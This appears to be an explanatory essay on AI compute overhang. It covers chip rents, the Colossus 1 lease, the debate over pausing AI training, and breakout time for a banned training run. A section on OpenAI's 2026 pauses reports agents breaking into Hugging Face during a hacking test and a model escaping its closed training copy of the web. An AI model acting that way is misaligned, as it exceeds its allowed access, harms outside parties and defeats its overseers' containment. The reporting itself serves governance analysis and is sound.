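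Two competing inventors can run as many copies between them as one could alone, but each has only half the chips for its largest training run. At five points per tenfold increase in compute, halving the run lowers the test score by 1.5 points. Their bidding also pushes the rent up towards $3.50, where the method only just breaks even. The chip owners would then collect up to $24.5 million an hour, and the inventors would keep almost nothing. Both inventors would still have made the jump, so their low profits wouldn't mean that little had changed.

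### When cheap rents change the number of chips

Rents also affect how many chips people buy, which the example has so far held fixed. A rent of 50 cents an hour is less than half of the $1.16 an hour that a new $30,000 chip has to earn to pay for itself, so nobody would buy new chips for low-value work. If buyers cancel orders for 2 million such chips, those chips won't be there when the method arrives.

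Lenders can have the same effect. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a newsletter essay predicting trouble for the AI industry, cites a Bloomberg interview about loans secured on chips. Lenders who had lent 80% of a chip's value in the summer of 2026 wanted to lend only 50–60% by the autumn. The buyer of a $30,000 chip would then need $12,000 to $15,000 of its own money instead of $6,000.

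Renting doesn't explain all of this, because a company that could never rent out its surplus would earn nothing from idle chips and have even more reason to buy cautiously. A rental market makes overbuying less risky, which encourages large orders. But each surplus chip that reaches the market lowers the rent for everyone else. Whether the world ends up with more chips or fewer depends on which effect is stronger, and we can't determine that from the invented figures.

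Cheap compute also attracts new uses. Most of them needn't affect the jump, because a new use worth 60 cents an hour is as easy to outbid as an old one. But some could grow into valuable businesses. If the businesses renting the million formerly idle chips eventually earned $5 an hour from each one, the method worth $4 could no longer outbid them, and the jump factor would fall to 600. Their success might then lead somebody to buy more chips.

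Experiments are probably the more important new use. When rents are low, more groups can afford to try an unusual idea, so one of them may find the new method earlier. Second Thoughts reports a doubling every seven months. At that rate, a discovery seven months earlier would come when there were half as many chips. In the example, 3.5 million chips would be redeployable instead of 7 million, and the jump factor would be 350 if the test still took 10,000 chips.

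Wider experimentation might also show that the method works on fewer chips. That would raise the jump factor without improving the final result. The method ends up running on 7 million chips either way, but a first test on 5,000 chips produces a weaker system for comparison than a test on 10,000. Low rents can also make progress more gradual. If researchers used 10,000 chips in January, 100,000 in May and a million in September, a move to 7 million in October would multiply the compute by only seven, and people would have had nine months to notice the progress.

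### The graphics cards that Ethereum released

Millions of chips lost their main use at once when Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining on September 15, 2022. Until then, "miners" confirmed its transactions and earned new coins by running an enormous number of simple calculations on graphics cards. Ethereum then switched to a system that gives this job to people who deposit coins as security.

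The network had been doing roughly 900 trillion calculations a second. A graphics card of the time could do between 30 million and 100 million a second, so matching that rate would have taken 9 million to 30 million cards. At a typical 60 million each, it would have taken 15 million. The actual number of cards was somewhat lower because specialized mining machines did part of the work.

Miners could switch to another currency within minutes, and many did. The mining power of Ethereum Classic, an older branch of the same currency, rose severalfold in a day. But the total payout there didn't grow with the number of miners, so each card earned much less. Soon many cards earned less than their electricity cost, and their owners switched them off, so market clearing did not keep these cards busy.

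Other owners sold their cards, mostly to gamers. Prices had already dropped a long way by then. A used RTX 3080, a popular Nvidia card, sold for well over $1,000 at the start of 2022 and for roughly half as much by September. The switch can't explain the whole fall, since cryptocurrency prices had crashed and new cards had become easier to buy. Ethereum's developers had also announced their plans years in advance, so owners had plenty of time to sell.

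Very few of the cards suited large AI models. Mining Ethereum took a little over 5 gigabytes of memory, and most mining cards had between 6 and 12. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would take 35 cards with 10 gigabytes each just to hold one copy. Miners had also saved money by attaching many cards to one cheap computer through slow connections. The slow connections didn't affect mining, because the cards hardly communicate, but they would have severely slowed training.

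The cards were good enough for some smaller models. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released a few weeks before the switch, could run on a single gaming card. CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out AI chips, started as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business mainly on newly bought data center chips.

In late September 2022, after Ethereum stopped mining and about two months before ChatGPT came out, millions of chips were idle. They would have been almost useless for training the model behind ChatGPT, so the stock of chips that could be redeployed to large language models hardly changed, though the stock for image generation may have grown considerably.

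### Colossus 1

The most important recent case, Colossus 1, involves chips that were much better suited to AI. It was xAI's first big data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates the data center's capacity at 276,000 H100 equivalents, or about 1.4% of all the AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

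On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole Colossus 1 site. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it would have access to over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". SpaceX published the terms two weeks later in its share prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The fee also covered some capacity at a newer site, Colossus II, so the rent for the chips at Colossus 1 alone can't be calculated from it.

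SpaceX wrote that the arrangement allowed it to "monetize unused compute capacity". SpaceX added that it could still take the capacity back for its own projects if needed, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

It isn't clear how much of this capacity had been idle. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX was moving its training to the newer site. An analyst quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) said that Colossus 1 had capacity that users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, "never grew into". The same article cites a report that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, but notes that this could reflect low demand, inefficient use or both. Busy chips also run far below their peak speed, so the 11% figure doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle.

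The chips may have been worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Epoch AI puts the mix at 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. In a single training run, the faster chips would often have to wait for the slower ones. Inference avoids this because each copy of a model can run on machines of one kind. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) suggests that the mix was a major reason SpaceX rented the site out.

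Anthropic mainly needed compute for inference. On the day of the announcement, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for many paying customers, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Epoch AI assumes, based on the promised schedule, that Anthropic was using the site by June 1. If so, more than 200,000 chips changed users less than four weeks after the announcement. Musk had met senior people at Anthropic only the week before the announcement, though the two companies may have started negotiating earlier.

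The deal changed which company could redirect the chips without adding to the world's supply. Anthropic can put a new method on its rented chips as soon as its engineers are ready. SpaceX has to give 90 days' notice, so with a redirection window of one month, Colossus 1 no longer counts among the chips SpaceX can redeploy. SpaceX would also lose the rent if it took the site back, whereas it would have lost no income by using idle chips.

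SpaceX wanted to keep that option. In CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by the notice period. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other customers would readily take the capacity if Anthropic left.

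By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had committed themselves for longer. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, described agreements worth up to $120.5 billion that run into 2029. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that either company could have left by early November 2026 under the terms SpaceX published in June, whereas the earliest exits under the new terms fall between April and June 2027. SpaceX has therefore agreed to wait much longer before it can take back its chips, in return for more rent.

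SpaceX has also divided its capacity among several tenants. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave with 90 days' notice from 2027. Anyone outside these companies would need an agreement with every tenant to use all of SpaceX's rented chips for one training run.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are even stricter. Infobae reports that they mostly can't be cancelled and that Anthropic has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. These terms keep the chips away from other bidders but make them cheap for Anthropic to redirect, because it owes the rent either way and loses only the value of the work it interrupts.

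Some of the SpaceX capacity may soon be surplus again. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic wouldn't keep the SpaceX contract beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

On November 25, SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), SpaceX was already offering the chips to others for about $5 an hour, with delivery possible from early 2027. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed this. The number matches Epoch AI's count of H200s at Colossus 1, so these may be the same chips. If the report is right, SpaceX was looking for new tenants months before Anthropic was due to leave, and the chips may never stand idle.

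### Rents in late 2026

Renting an H100 cost $3.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index from the price tracker Ornn that Waters cites. The price had fallen 4.2% in a month but was still well above its level at the start of the year. Another tracker, Silicon Data, put the price at just under $2 in January and close to $3 in August.

The rise was uneven. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), citing Ornn figures published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports a drop of about 23% in the first quarter and a recovery from the spring. It gives the increase from January to October as 54%, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% from the same source. Both increases are surprising for a four-year-old chip, since buyers normally expect old hardware to become cheaper to rent.

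At a rent of $3.19 and a switching cost of 50 cents, a new method would have to be worth about $3.69 per chip-hour before anyone could profitably rent an H100 for it.

Higher rents can shrink a jump by making it unprofitable to switch chips to a method. If inference in the invented example became worth $4 per chip-hour instead of $3, the method worth $4 could no longer cover the cost of switching those 4 million chips, and the jump factor would fall from 700 to 300. But the method's value might rise too. A method that answers the same questions with half as many chips saves more money when chips are expensive, so it could still displace existing work during a shortage.

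Money doesn't always get a buyer chips quickly in a tight market. *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, from the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which publishes Chinese compute prices, describes a customer who tried in early September to rent H100 servers for three months. The customer offered up to 100,000 yuan per server a month, about a fifth more than the average rent SMM reported in that region, and still found none. A higher offer might have persuaded an existing tenant to leave, but someone would have had to find that tenant and negotiate. A forecaster who looked only at prices would have expected this customer to get the chips.

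Shortages also encourage longer contracts. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports that sellers in northwestern China were asking record rents for H200 servers on five-year contracts, and that customers were signing long contracts mainly to secure enough machines. These contracts make it harder for an outsider with a new method to rent those chips within a month.

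Cloud companies rent out surplus compute as "spot" capacity, at a discount, on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. Waters cites a CoreWeave price list with H100s at $2.46 an hour on these terms and $6.16 without them. Microsoft's prices were $2.27 and $12.29. A count of idle compute would exclude these chips because customers are using them, yet their owners could put them to another use within minutes. They may be the most redeployable chips on the market, but these prices don't show how many there are.

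Waters reads the late-November price cuts as the start of a glut. SpaceX had cut its rates for small groups of Nvidia's newest chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. New Street Research, an analyst firm cited by CafeF, thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid. It also expected SpaceX to almost double its spending on AI chips in 2027. One month of slightly lower H100 rents is consistent with either view.

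Even a glut might not leave many chips idle. H100 rents would have to fall by about 90%, from $3.19 to 30 cents, before owners had a reason to switch the chips off, as the Ethereum miners did. As rents fell, people would use chips for less valuable work, which a new method could displace at lower cost. The stock of redeployable chips could therefore grow a great deal while almost no chips were idle.

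## What the distinction changes in the debate over pausing AI training

A pause on training more powerful AI would probably not stop chip production. Opponents of a pause argue that hardware would therefore keep accumulating, and that when the pause ended, a developer could use all of it at once for a training run far larger than any before.

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an AI Impacts article by Jeffrey Heninger, illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI abilities, which a government then lifts completely. AI would improve extremely fast until it returned to its earlier trend. Safety researchers would have less time to study the most advanced models, and everyone else would have less time to get used to each new level of ability. Anyone who expects this might prefer developers to use as much hardware as they can at every stage.

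Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, though he was defending early development rather than opposing a pause. He wrote that if AGI came soon, there would be less of a compute overhang, so progress from the first AGI to much stronger systems would probably be slower, leaving more time to work on safety and to adapt.

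Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reasoning in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. Besides their point about thresholds, they argue that AI could become much more efficient, since a data center uses as much power as a small city while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. Keeping every chip busy until then would not prevent this. They also doubt that a rapid succession of smarter AIs would teach anyone how to make AIs care about what their designers want.

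They add that Altman showed his argument was hollow by rushing to build far more hardware. His plans were large. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* describes a letter of intent between OpenAI and Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI's capacity more than tripled in 2025 to about 1.9 gigawatts, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*, and Altman eventually wants to build a gigawatt every week.

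Whether this contradicts his argument depends on which chips count toward an overhang. If only idle chips count, Altman can reply that OpenAI keeps its chips busy and so adds nothing to it. If redeployable chips count too, each new data center adds hardware that could be switched to the next method, and the charge is fair. But the charge concerns Altman's consistency, and the argument about a pause could be right even if he didn't believe it.

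### What a pause leaves behind

Suppose a company uses half of its 100,000 chips to train its largest model and half to answer customers' questions. A government then bans large training runs for two years, and the company moves the training chips to inference, where it finds enough customers to use them all. No chip is ever idle, so if an overhang is defined as idle compute, the pause creates none, however many chips the company buys.

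The redeployable total can grow a great deal over the same two years, depending on how many chips the company buys and how many of them it could return to training within the redirection window, here one month.

| Purchases during the pause | Chips at the end | Chips that can train within a month | Largest run, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 50,000 | Same size |
| Enough to double the stock | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2 times |
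| Stock doubles every seven months | 1.08 million | 540,000 | 11 times |
| Same growth, but only a tenth can return | 1.08 million | 108,000 | 2 times |
| Same growth, but all new chips are on slow networks | 1.08 million | 50,000 | Same size |

Second Thoughts reported that the world's AI capacity was doubling every seven months. If each tenfold increase in compute adds five points to a test score, a run 11 times larger adds about five points, and a run twice as large adds one and a half.

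Without the pause, the company's largest run could also have grown elevenfold over the two years, but in several steps. The pause makes the growth abrupt without making it larger. People would still have had two more years before the strongest model arrived, so opponents of a pause have to show that the abruptness does more harm than the delay does good.

The slow networks in the last row don't matter for running copies of a model. In a comment on the AI Impacts article about cruxes for overhang, a reader estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on about eight. If the first model trained after the pause also needed eight chips, the company could run 135,000 copies of it, compared with 12,500 on its original stock. A pause that limits only training could therefore still be followed by a big jump in the number of copies, even if the next training run is no larger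 than the last.

### Catching up or resuming

More hardware leads to a sudden improvement only if developers can use it well as soon as the pause ends. Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, compares two simplified models of what happens when a developer resumes training. In one, progress continues at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind for good. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and the developer catches up with it afterwards. He expects the truth to be in between.

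Both models fit into one formula. If *g* is the normal progress per year, *T* is the length of the pause in years, and *c* is the share of the missed progress that developers recover at once, then

sudden gain = *c* × *g* × *T*.

The share of lost progress that developers recover after a pause, *c*, is 0 if progress resumes from where it stopped and 1 if they catch up fully. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-year pause would be followed by a jump of about 28 points if developers caught up fully, or about 14 if they recovered half.

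Hardware alone is unlikely to bring *c* close to 1, because developers learn from runs of intermediate size, which a pause prevents. Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress leads to further progress, since better models speed up research, earn money for the next model, and attract investors and skilled staff. These effects would be weaker during a pause, so the curve that developers are supposed to catch up with would rise more slowly.

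The same question matters to a leading company that pauses alone. It keeps most of its lead if it can catch up afterwards, but loses as much time as it paused if it can only resume.

A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, or a developer to evade it. Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable. A limit could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival country's success. To avoid a sudden end, a regulator can raise the limit gradually. In the example with an elevenfold increase, doubling the permitted size of a training run every three months would spread the increase over about ten months. A regulator could also replace a fixed limit with regular audits that include safety tests.

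A pause on training gets easier to evade as hardware accumulates. Inspectors can watch for runs above 10²⁶ operations much more easily than for runs above 10²⁰, because far fewer places can carry them out. If the world's stock of chips grows elevenfold, many more owners can reach any given limit.

### Heninger's search in other technologies

Heninger searched the history of other technologies for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress while an important input kept improving. For AI the input is chips, and for a vehicle it might be the engine. He used the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, which mostly cover costs and quantities produced, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden progress. He looked through several hundred graphs for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend, and he investigated the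 cause wherever he found that pattern. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

His answer to the question in his title was no. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Someone set a new record in 1947, but rapid progress began only in 1963, with the first record by a jet-powered car. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. The record then rose very quickly for two years, without quite reaching the old trend, and stopped again.

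Air forces and airlines were using the engines, and car builders needed only a few, so the record is a small example of a redeployable input, not an idle one. But it is a poor guide to the size of an AI jump. The cars, which couldn't carry many more engines, improved by using a better one, whereas an AI developer can also use eleven times as many chips in one run.

Progress in optical cables paused because of the technology itself, although the graph, with its pause and complete return to the trend, looked even more like an overhang. One new generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as physicists exhausted one design and found another.

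Prohibition was closer to a pause on AI training. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while general industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing alcohol. Heninger could not find good data on production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Few of the several hundred graphs show an external pause that later ended completely, and most technologies in the sample never had the opportunity to develop an overhang. The search is therefore better evidence that such pauses are rare than that jumps fail to follow them. Heninger offers some reasons why they are rare. The coalition that wins a temporary ban will usually still be there to extend it. When American scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, they replaced it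 with strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and students, and talent returns slowly.

His last explanation concerns demand for hardware. Racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines could improve while the record stayed the same. But AI accounts for a large share of the world's GPU purchases. A ban on AI progress would reduce sales, leaving chip makers with less money and less reason to improve their products.

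The main reply is that companies need AI chips for inference as well as training. How much demand a pause removes depends on what it bans. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, while all research and development took almost three-quarters. A ban on the largest runs would hardly have affected OpenAI's purchases, but a ban on all AI research could have reduced them sharply until inference grew enough to replace the lost demand.

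For the stock of hardware to keep growing at today's pace during a long pause, demand for inference would have to keep rising without better models. Buyers who expected rental prices to fall would also order fewer chips. The pause would therefore probably end with less hardware than if today's growth had continued, though still more than at the start if existing models kept gaining users.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

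In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company immediately halted work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted that work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

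OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on August 28, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold. Many other activities never stopped, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

The second pause began on September 20, after a model found a way out of the closed copy of the web that OpenAI uses for training. This time OpenAI stopped RL training and internal inference of its frontier models. Both resumed on October 1, as OpenAI announced three weeks later. The Tribune covered the pause in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

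OpenAI has not published an account of what the freed chips did during either pause, so we can't assume they were idle. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety in August, which could mean staff as well as chips. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. During the September pause, it had teams of agents search its research systems for weaknesses. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has since reserved "substantial compute" for such tests.

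Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the only public cost estimate, from experts who said the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even $15 million would pay for less than three hours of all the compute OpenAI has committed to for 2026.

Leaving the chips idle would have been expensive. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The size of the paused runs is not public. If those runs used 100,000 GPUs in September, the 11 days came to about 26 million chip-hours, or about $84 million at the late-November rental price of an H100.

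*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11, between the two pauses, that OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity. The large RL run had restarted two weeks before that report. Either OpenAI valued the run more than the new subscriptions, or it couldn't easily switch the run's chips to serving subscribers.

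These pauses were too short to show whether progress catches up afterward or resumes without catching up. At a doubling every seven months, the world's AI capacity grows by less than 4% in 11 days. At 14 index points a year, a full catch-up after 11 days would add 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from the usual differences between models. OpenAI could also keep learning during the August pause because smaller training runs continued.

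The pauses are more informative about restarting. In August, the hardware was already there, but restarting training took weeks of security work, and many jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to systems with stronger isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also presents pausing training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra as part of OpenAI's approach. A company that must complete a review before a large run can't restart as fast as its chips would allow.

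### Measuring conversion time

To estimate how large a jump could follow a pause, a regulator could measure conversion time, which is how long an owner would need to switch chips from permitted work, such as inference, to a banned training run. The regulator would learn little from counting idle chips.

Training and inference are already closely linked at some AI companies. Muppidi reported that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, told an audience to "stop talking about training versus inference". Hoeschele said models would ideally be running, training and improving all the time. Chips that serve customers can already switch easily to the part of RL in which the model writes answers.

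Other inference hardware may be much harder to convert. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* explains that frontier training and high-volume inference have different requirements for chips, networks, software and power. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of systems from the chip maker Cerebras to produce answers faster. That equals about 40% of its capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI couldn't use those systems in a large training run, a regulator who counted them in full would overstate the risk.

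Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains 3–5% uranium-235 and bomb material about 90%, and the same centrifuges can make both. "Breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it used its plants to do so.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its yardstick for one bomb. Producing that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Fueling one large power reactor takes about 100,000 units a year, so an enrichment plant with that capacity could in principle do the work for a bomb in 18 days, plus the time to rearrange its centrifuges. If it started from reactor fuel, about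 70% of the work would already be done, leaving five or six days. A civilian plant with no idle centrifuges can therefore have a very short breakout time.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took this into account by limiting both the centrifuges in use and the spare ones. Iran could keep about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, but it had to put most of its others into monitored storage and reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. US officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

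For AI, the equivalent figure is

breakout time = conversion time + *R* ÷ (*n* × *p*),

where *R* is the number of operations in the banned run, *n* is the number of chips the owner can convert, and *p* is the number of useful operations each performs per second. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed manages about 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take a million of them 29 days. If conversion took a week, the breakout time would be 36 days. If the owner first had to spend six months installing faster connections, it would be about seven months. With only 100,000 chips, the run itself would take more than nine months, and a week of conversion would hardly matter.

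The comparison with uranium has limits. Physics fixes how much work it takes to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows how many operations a dangerous AI would need, and better algorithms keep lowering the number. Inspectors can also measure enrichment in a uranium sample, whereas a chip generating answers for RL looks much like one generating answers for customers. AI is more urgent in one respect, because a developer can copy a finished model onto other chips immediately, while a country with weapons-grade uranium still has to build the bomb.

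Most of the work of building a reasoning model is done in pre-training. A rule that limited only complete training runs would not cover reasoning training, which takes little compute and can be added to an existing model, as DeepSeek did.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, published a draft international agreement that would cover both routes. It would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model to 10²³. The general limit is strict, since training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations.

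The draft would let people keep using existing AI systems, but it would not exempt the chips that run them. Countries would have to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in declared facilities, where inspectors could check what it was running. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A data center with 10,000 H100s serving customers could do it in about three days once it had switched them to training.

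Under the draft, inspectors would also monitor chip production so that new chips went to declared facilities. Monitoring wouldn't stop those facilities from growing. If the data center expanded to 100,000 chips, inspectors would have about seven hours, plus the conversion time, to notice a banned run before it passed the limit.
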